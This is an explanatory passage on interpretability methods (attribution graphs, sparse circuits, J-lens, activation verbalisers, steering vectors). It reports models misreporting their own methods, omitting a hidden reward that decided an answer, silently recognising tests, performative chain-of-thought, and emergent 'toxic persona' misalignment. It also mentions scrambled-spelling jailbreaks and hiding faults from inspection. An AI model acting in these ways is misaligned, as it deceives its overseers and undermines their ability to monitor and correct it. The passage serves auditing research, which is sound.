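The same feature was also active in text that contained no written sums, such as an academic citation for volume 36 of a journal, published in 1995. The model seems to have calculated the year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. What they had learned from simple sums let them predict the effect of this change on a very different kind of input.

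When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph showed no sign of that method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. A model's description of its own method therefore needs checking even when its answer is right and it has no reason to mislead anyone.

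### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which they chose themselves. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

Many of the failures come from the frozen attention patterns. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model will probably continue with "Sally", because it attends to what followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text but not why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

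The correction terms make the output come out right, but nobody can interpret them, so they also hide much of the computation. In one test, a user requested malicious software in scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. The graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of correction terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is especially worrying for safety, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use strange inputs.

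The transcoder may also reproduce the network's output while misrepresenting the steps that led to it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small logical network whose mechanism was known. The transcoders could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations, which gave the right behaviour but hid how the network produced it. This is a failure of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. Ameisen and colleagues had found a possible example in their own work. In a graph made with separate transcoders for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthened each other, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

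Arora and colleagues avoid this kind of error by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons, with no stand-in.

Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic that their method will eventually help audit models for deception or hidden goals. For now, they say, failing to find a problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe. Their caution is justified because the method's most serious gaps are in the places where someone might hide something.

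### Networks with very few connections

Researchers could instead train networks that are easier to take apart, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

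The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part of the model frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

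One circuit chooses the quotation mark that closes a Python string. Python allows single or double quotes, but a string must end with the same kind it began with. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

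A more complicated circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that averaging would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets among 10 word-pieces give an average of 0.2, but among 100 they give only 0.02. The model did close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. They could also make it add an extra bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

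Understanding the circuit let the researchers predict a failure on inputs they hadn't tried and explain why it would happen. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so a mechanism found in a sparse model may sometimes reveal a weakness in other models.

However, Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the kind of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other kind. A similar experiment on a different task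 had a smaller effect.

Two follow-ups had mixed results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. This goes further than finding a circuit for a chosen task, because a weight may do different jobs in different circuits. But *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduced the main OpenAI results and found evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute.

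A search that tries many ways to cut down a network may find one that does the task by a method the full network doesn't use. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing the rest of the network at its average values is an imperfect test. A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the change shouldn't matter, then checks whether the behaviour survives. One of the researchers behind the sparse models writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the strictest measures they can think of give every existing method a score of "precisely zero". The researcher still argues for continuing because circuits have become much simpler since 2022, when an explanation of how a model picks the right name in a sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLPs.

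### When several explanations pass

Even a circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one. Suppose the small network from the start of this section has two more neurons. Neuron C is active when only the first input is on, and neuron D when only the second is. The network then computes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A - 2B) + \tfrac{1}{2}(C + D)$$

and answers "exactly one" if the result is above 0.25. A researcher who keeps only A and B gets 0.5 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so this circuit is always right. Its explanation is that the network counts the inputs and corrects for the case where both are on. Another researcher keeps only C and D, gets the same numbers, and concludes that the network checks for each input appearing alone. Both circuits pass the test, but they share no neurons and have different explanations.

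In this case a second test would help. Removing either circuit leaves the network working, which shows that neither fully explains the behaviour. Larger networks can have many overlapping circuits, which may be harder to separate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several valid interpretations, and that different algorithms could pass the same causal tests.

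The difference between two explanations hardly matters if they predict the same behaviour on every input, including after any change a developer might make. It matters when the explanations agree on the tests but disagree elsewhere, as they might if one describes a sound method and the other a shortcut.

Another problem lies in how researchers match an algorithm to a network. They might propose that a network adds two numbers and then checks whether the total is even. To test this, they need a rule for reading "the total" from the activations. They then change the activations so that the rule gives a different total, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

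In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any algorithm will fit any network if there is no limit on how complicated the rule can be. This is because the rule can do the computation itself. If the activations only preserve the two original numbers in some scrambled form, a complicated enough rule can unscramble and add them, producing a total that the network never computed. Sutter and colleagues also perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

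This result doesn't undermine every circuit. The explanation of modular addition uses only sines and cosines that appear as simple directions in the activations, and those directions connect straight to the output weights. This restriction makes a false match much harder to find, but it relies on the assumption that networks store information simply, and a network could store some things in a more complicated way. So when researchers claim to have found an algorithm, they should report how flexible their matching rule was and whether it also fits a random network.

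### How hard the search can be

Finding a circuit can also take too much computation. A layer with 512 neurons has $2^{512}$ subsets, or about $10^{154}$, which is too many to test one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi and colleagues (2025) proved that for many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, no method can be fast on every network unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help, though some looser versions of the problem can be solved quickly.

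These worst-case results show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but they don't show that the networks companies train are among them. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve logic problems that are just as hard in the worst case, because real designs have structure that a program can use. Trained networks may have useful structure too. The network that learned modular addition has 512 neurons, and Nanda and colleagues explained it without searching through the $10^{154}$ subsets of them, because they noticed waves in its weights.

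The results also don't show that large networks will be manageable. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, a faster search wouldn't help. Worst cases also matter more when someone is trying to create them. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce a network that resists inspection, but a person who wanted to hide a fault in a model would have a reason to make one.

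## Translating a model's internal state into words

Researchers can try to read what a model is representing at one moment directly from the residual stream, without working out its whole circuit. This might be a fact, a planned rhyme or the conclusion that the model is being tested. Some tools turn activations into words by a fixed calculation. Other methods use language models trained to describe activations. Researchers can also skip the activations and read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

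### Applying the output layer early

A language model turns its final residual stream into a score for every word-piece by multiplying it by a fixed table of weights, $W_U$. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same table to the stream at an earlier layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, norm rescales it, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words the model would most likely output if the remaining layers did nothing.

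The logit lens fails when earlier layers store information differently from the last one. Suppose the stream is only two numbers, and the output table uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "ant". If a middle layer stores "spider" in the second number and later layers move it to the first, applying the logit lens to the middle layer gives "ant".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a long paper from Anthropic, corrects for this by measuring what later layers usually do to a signal. In the example, raising the second number by 0.1 at the middle layer raises the first by 0.1 at the end. A table of all such effects is called a Jacobian, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses an average one for each layer:

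$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The average covers a thousand prompts, every position $t$ in each prompt, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. On a single prompt about capitals, a signal for France might mainly raise the score of "Paris". Averaged over many prompts that use France in different ways, the signal mainly raises the score of "France" itself. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves its input unchanged.

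When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the J-lens list first, then 42 a little deeper in the network, and 49 only in the final layers. An older method, the tuned lens, uses a correction trained for each layer to match the model's eventual output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to show the final answer without intermediate steps like these.

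### Swapping one concept for another

A word on the list might not affect the model's output, so in the paper's most important experiments, the researchers change the words and observe the output. Each word has a direction in the stream. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the researchers swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it outputs 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the output to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

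Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to get the number. If the spider direction simply included a bit of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The paper defines the J-space component of an activation as the part that a few J-lens directions can reproduce (typically up to 25, each in a positive amount). This component never accounted for more than about 10% of the variation in the model's activations. To test whether it mattered more than its size suggests, the researchers built a direction for each middle step without using the lens, then split each direction into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept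 the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

Some behaviour doesn't depend on the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens in all these cases, so finding a word there doesn't establish that the model is using it for the task.

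The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, leaving in place those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 classified the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But the strongest version of this removal cut its accuracy to nearly zero on questions that needed an unstated middle step.

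Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace. In that neuroscience theory, information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once. They claim that the J-space has many of the same functions because the model can report its contents, reason with them and pass them to different tasks. They do not claim that language models reproduce the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

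The J-lens can name only concepts that are a single word-piece, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that a model reads) comes out as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and some lists are unintelligible. A well-practised bad behaviour might also bypass the J-space, as continuing in Spanish did. For these reasons, the paper doesn't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough for safety. Nearly all its experiments used Anthropic's own models, although at least one outside project, *JLence*, has rebuilt the method for small open models.

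### Training a model to describe activations

Activation verbalisers are language models trained to describe a model's internal state in whole sentences, which can express relations that a list of words can't. Training usually starts from a copy of the model being described.

Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced one version, LatentQA, in 2024. Their training data came from conversations in which a model had hidden instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate. The verbaliser received activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the correct answer was based on the hidden instructions.

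In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a verbaliser on a wider mixture of about a million examples. They kept Pan's questions and added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive. They also trained the verbaliser to predict up to 20 word-pieces that came just before or after a stretch of activations, a task that needs no labels and so works on any text. To feed in an activation, they rescaled it to the length of the vector already in the verbaliser's stream at a placeholder word, then added it to that vector.

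The oracles were tested on models with planted secrets. Twenty models had learned to play a game like Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle got the word right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, a model followed instructions written in base64 and kept them secret, and the oracle recovered them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. None of the oracles had been trained on activations from a model with a planted secret. These are clear improvements, but the oracle still got the Taboo word wrong about four times in five.

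Both methods need questions whose answers somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement at Anthropic by training two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. A reconstructor gets only the paragraphs and has to produce the activation again, as $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that makes the reconstruction accurate, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

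$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

A paragraph can score well without being true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. They admit that this prompt "leads the witness" and adds unknown biases. When a paragraph later reads like a report of somebody's thoughts, at least some of that style comes from the summaries.

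The accuracy of these descriptions depends on how it is measured. On one classification test, a grader using only the descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations was right 86% of the time, up from 83% before the main training. The descriptions often contained false statements about the text the model had been reading, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as training went on.

### Where a fluent description comes from

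Language models are good at filling in plausible details, which is the main danger of using one to translate activations into words. An activation might carry little more than "Korean history", but a verbaliser can add the name of a king or a chronicle because texts on that subject usually contain one. The reader has no way to tell which words came from the activation.

A verbaliser can also be right for the wrong reason. Activations contain a lot of information about the preceding text, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and then answer as any reader of it would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this text inversion. If the model has just read an angry letter and the oracle outputs "anger", we have learned nothing about the model that we couldn't have learned by reading the letter.

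One control is to compare the oracle with a model that gets only the text. Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle with the last 50 activations scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than an ordinary copy of the model that had the whole text. It scored 1.26 with only the final activation. They also wrote new training questions about what a model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. Together with other changes, these questions raised the oracle's score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

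Resampling, or asking the oracle the same question several times, is another easy check. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but it left answers for only 19.4% of cases and discarded most of the right ones. Agreement also can't expose a mistake that the oracle makes every time. Some of these models said "No" to almost any yes-or-no question, so their samples would agree even when the answer was wrong.

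A planted secret appears nowhere in the text, so a verbaliser can't guess it from there, but the test works only if the verbaliser hasn't already learned the secret. Karvonen and colleagues started their oracles from the original model, which had not been trained on the secret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started one of their autoencoders from a model that already had a hidden motive, learned partly from documents about an invented Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, which could have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own memory. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer did not mention the motive, which is some evidence that the activation mattered.

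The autoencoder's reconstructor allows further checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. They also tested whether the two models were using a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

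Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. These findings concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up. The error rate could be quite different for claims that can't be checked this way, such as that a model "suspects" something.

Claims about the model itself need another test, such as editing the description. When Claude Opus 4.6 had finished the first line of a couplet with "grab it", the description mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words, and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" only some of the time, and some of the lines were odd.

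The most convincing check on the verbaliser's descriptions came from the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker, long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Invented descriptions would have been unlikely to lead them to these examples.

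### The model's own written reasoning

Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Reading it requires no special tools, and Bauer and colleagues say it gives the same insight as an oracle in many settings.

A model's written reasoning is likely to be informative because a network has a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation has to continue in the text, where later steps can use the earlier ones. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at maths problems that it had to answer directly, but its performance declined far less when it could write out its steps. This suggests that part of the calculation took place in the written steps.

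But a model can describe a method it didn't use, as Claude did when it said it carried the 1, and it can leave out what decided its answer. In one small experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a hidden instruction containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The omission is clear even without a verbaliser, because the formula was the only change. The effect was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

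The researchers found a wider gap when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. They counted a transcript if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen activations indicated this awareness. More than 5% of transcripts counted on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in its writing. Among ordinary coding sessions, 4% counted, and both of those sessions were about designing tests. The measure also fell or stayed level when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as it should if it tracks what the model represents. It can't be read as a probability, since checking 100 activations instead of 50 would give a higher figure.

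Written reasoning can also be for show. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to look for what it calls performative chain-of-thought. If a probe can read the final answer from the activations after the first sentence, and the model then writes ten more paragraphs apparently weighing the options, those paragraphs probably didn't determine the answer.

Developers can't assume that a model's written reasoning will stay as useful as it is now. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. Software that scans written reasoning for trouble can detect it only if the model writes it down, and a more capable model won't necessarily do so.

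### What would show a reading to be wrong

Each of these sources can fail a test, but the tests are different:

| Source | Evidence against a reading |
|---|---|
| J-lens | Swapping the word for another leaves the behaviour unchanged |
| Activation verbaliser | The claim contradicts the text, changes from sample to sample, or makes no difference to the reconstruction |
| Written reasoning | Something never mentioned changes the answer, or the answer stays the same when someone alters the reasoning |

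The J-lens has the cleanest test, because researchers use the same direction to read a word and to swap it for another. But a failed swap can have more than one explanation. For example, swaps of number words often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model does small sums outside the J-space or stores numbers in a form that the lens reads badly.

Verbalisers can express the most, but their descriptions are the hardest to refute. A vague statement such as "the model is considering several approaches" will pass every check in the table, so Bauer and colleagues score their oracles on vagueness as well as accuracy. Asking an oracle a question adds another risk, because the question can suggest a plausible answer. Asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian does this, whereas an autoencoder that brings up Russian unprompted has had no such hint.

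It is much harder to show that a description has left something out. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the autoencoder's descriptions did. This was partly because the descriptions covered only fifty activations from a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of activations right next to the sentence in which the model wrote that it was being tested didn't mention it.

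## Steering a model from the inside

Every tool for reading a model's internal state leaves things out, and it is hard to know what. That would matter less if developers could steer a model safely without a complete account of it, but a well-known theorem seems to rule this out.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control in machines and living things, published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Their proof supports a much weaker claim than the title, which, taken literally, would mean that nobody could control an AI system well without a model of how it works.

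Conant and Ashby considered a system whose state $s$ varies at random. A regulator responds with an action $r$, and the state and the action together determine an outcome $z$. For a heating controller, the state might be the weather, the action how much heat to supply, and the outcome the temperature indoors. They called a regulator good if it made outcomes as predictable as possible, which they measured by entropy:

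$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is 0 when the outcome is always the same, and 1 when two outcomes are equally likely.

A regulator that responds differently to equally cold days, and so produces different indoor temperatures, can't be the best possible one. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to the more common result. If two actions lead to the same temperature, it can drop one of them without changing the result. The simplest of the best regulators therefore matches each state of the system to one action, which is why Conant and Ashby call it a model.

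Critics object that this is a model only in a very weak sense. A valve that is always shut keeps the flow from a pipe at zero, whatever the pressure. It is a perfect regulator by the entropy measure, and it matches every pressure to one action, but examining it would tell you nothing about the pressure. It may also be useless, since an outcome can be predictable without being good.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed a stronger version of the good regulator theorem in 2021. His regulator must store a summary of its observations before it is given one of many possible tasks. To do well at all of them, it must keep the information those observations contain about the system's state. This summary is closer to what people usually mean by a model, and the regulator's position is closer to that of a developer who can't foresee how people will use a system. But the theorem would still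 require only the regulator to contain a model. The people using it wouldn't need to understand the system, just as the owner of a thermostat doesn't need to understand heat.

### Dogs, aspirin and well-behaved people

People trained dogs for thousands of years without knowing how a dog's brain works. Doctors gave patients aspirin from 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't work out how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Doctors still don't fully know why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder.

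Medicine and dog training both depend on long experience with something that hardly changes. Human bodies are much the same from one decade to the next, so the results of a drug trial still apply to later patients. AI companies replace their models within months, and a method that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. Dogs are also easy to restrain when their training fails.

Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that people should expect no more of a general AI than they do of trained animals and well-behaved humans. By this standard, its behaviour should be acceptable almost always, to almost everyone it affects, but not necessarily the best possible.

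Minai argues that usefulness and safety conflict. A robot attendant in a nursing home would need autonomy, creativity and the ability to set its own smaller goals to cope with situations nobody had planned for. These abilities would let it work without constantly asking for instructions, but they would also let it deceive and disobey. Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible in principle for an agent like this.

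That is a reasonable argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't show that the lower standard is safe enough. "Almost always" doesn't specify the failure rate, which matters more for a model than for a person because thousands of copies may share the same fault. Minai himself gives other reasons to doubt the comparison, neither of which applies to training a dog. He expects such agents to out-think people and to keep learning in ways that could erase their original good behaviour.

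### Adding a direction to the activations

Trainers and doctors mostly work from outside, but researchers can also change a network's activations directly. This requires only a little understanding of the network. They need examples that show a trait, examples that lack it, and a layer where they can compare the two.

Let $P$ be the set of activations on examples that show the trait and $N$ the set on examples that lack it. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between the two averages:

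$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{h \in P} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{h \in N} h$$

While the model runs, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. A negative value pushes away from the trait.

Suppose the activations are only two numbers, the first for how cheerful an answer is and the second for how certain it sounds. Two cheerful examples have activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), which average (3, 2). Two neutral examples have (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (2, 1).

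Now suppose the model is about to answer a medical question, with activations (1, 0.5), and a later layer adds the words "I'm not sure" whenever the second number is below 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the activations become (3, 1.5). The answer is as cheerful as the average cheerful example and still includes "I'm not sure". With $\alpha = 2$, they become (5, 2.5), and the answer is even more cheerful but no longer includes those words.

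The added certainty was unintended and came from the cheerful examples, which also happened to sound more certain. Using (2, 0) instead is an obvious fix here because both numbers have labels, but a real steering vector has thousands of numbers without labels. Researchers can choose examples that match more closely, but this only removes differences they have thought of.

### When the push goes the wrong way

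Early work on steering vectors usually reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, on 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed a trait. They steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how quickly the model's preference for the trait rose as the strength increased. In several datasets, steering moved that preference in the wrong direction on almost half the questions.

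Averaging can easily produce this result. Suppose the trait corresponds to a change of +1 in some activation for six questions out of ten, and −1 for the other four. The average change is +0.2, so adding the vector pushes the activation the wrong way for those four.

The format of the questions mattered too. Tan and colleagues balanced the datasets so that the answer showing the trait was "A" as often as "B". Steering still worked better towards "A" on some datasets and towards "B" on others, which suggests that the vectors encoded more than the trait.

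Steering vectors often kept working when the prompt changed, but for several concepts they failed after ordinary changes. They carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

Later work has made these failures easier to anticipate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds two measurements that predict whether steering will work. The first is how far the examples with the trait lie from those without it, and the second is how well the individual differences agree with the overall vector, scored as an average cosine similarity. In the example with ten questions, that score is only 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer could take both measurements before steering the model. They predict how reliable a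 vector is overall, but not which inputs it will push the wrong way.

### Prompting does better

A developer who wants a model to be more cheerful can also just ask. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with internal methods on two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models had to carry out ordinary instructions while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model graded each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the benchmark combined the grades as a harmonic mean:

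$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but if any grade is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent essay about the bridge therefore scores zero if it ignores the instruction.

Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, averaged 0.615. The internal methods did worse, although most of them were very good at detecting whether a text contained the concept:

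| Internal method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any other method, but its direction was nearly useless for steering. A probe can use any pattern that separates text with the concept from text without it, including patterns that later layers don't use. For every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

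Poor labels may partly explain the sparse autoencoders' low score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the usual automatic labels with tags that people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, features in Gemma 2 9B steered almost as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. But they kept only the features that fitted their labels best, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from a list of automatic labels. The result therefore shows how well a good feature can steer, but developers may not find a good feature for the behaviour they want. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

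Prompting's lead matters less for safety than the scores suggest, because a prompt works only if the model follows it, and AxBench tested harmless topics on models trained to follow instructions. Internal methods are more useful when a model disobeys or when a prompt would spoil the result. For example, researchers use steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

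The difference between detecting something and controlling it also appears when researchers edit facts. To locate a fact, they often use a form of activation patching. They garble the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in", so that the model no longer outputs "Seattle". Then they restore the original activations at one layer and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. The layer where most of it returns seems to hold the fact, so it looks like the best layer to edit.

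Peter Hase and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023 by editing facts at different layers. They found that the patching results gave almost no guidance about which layer was best to edit. An edit could work well at a layer where the fact did not seem to be stored.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so edits at different layers can produce the same answer. Suppose a model is asked which city the Space Needle is in, and layer 6 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". An edit there could remove the 3. An edit at layer 20 could instead add 5 to the score for "Paris", and the model would say "Paris" in either case. But after the second edit, layer 6 still supplies "Seattle" to every layer in between. If someone asks which state the Space Needle is in, one of those layers might still use "Seattle" to answer "Washington". Two edits can therefore produce the same answer to the question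 a developer tests and have different effects on related questions.

Locating a fact in a model is still useful despite Hase's result, because knowing which parts of the model use the fact helps a developer predict what else an edit will change. But the developer has to test each edit separately, however well the fact has been mapped.

### Turning a villain up and down

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, is a more serious fault to correct by steering. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues compared average activations to find "persona vectors", their name for directions that correspond to character traits such as evil or sycophancy. Their method starts from a named trait, whereas OpenAI's researchers started from the misaligned model and looked for what had changed.

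Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the model on the same questions before and after the bad fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much more active they had become, and kept the top 1,000. They then added each feature's direction to the original model, one at a time. Ten features were best at making it misbehave without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

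The strongest of the ten features represented what the researchers called a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in misaligned models. The first result is partly due to selection, since the researchers had chosen features for that effect. The second is better evidence, because the same feature worked in several models with different bad training. Still, a company couldn't sell a model that gave an incoherent answer one time in ten, so the experiment is more useful for explaining the misalignment than for repairing it.

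Researchers outside OpenAI have found similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models whose weights anyone can download. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering the other way brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. They also traced the features to a sample of one million web documents from a collection used to train language models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models had probably learned the character from such stories long before fine-tuning.

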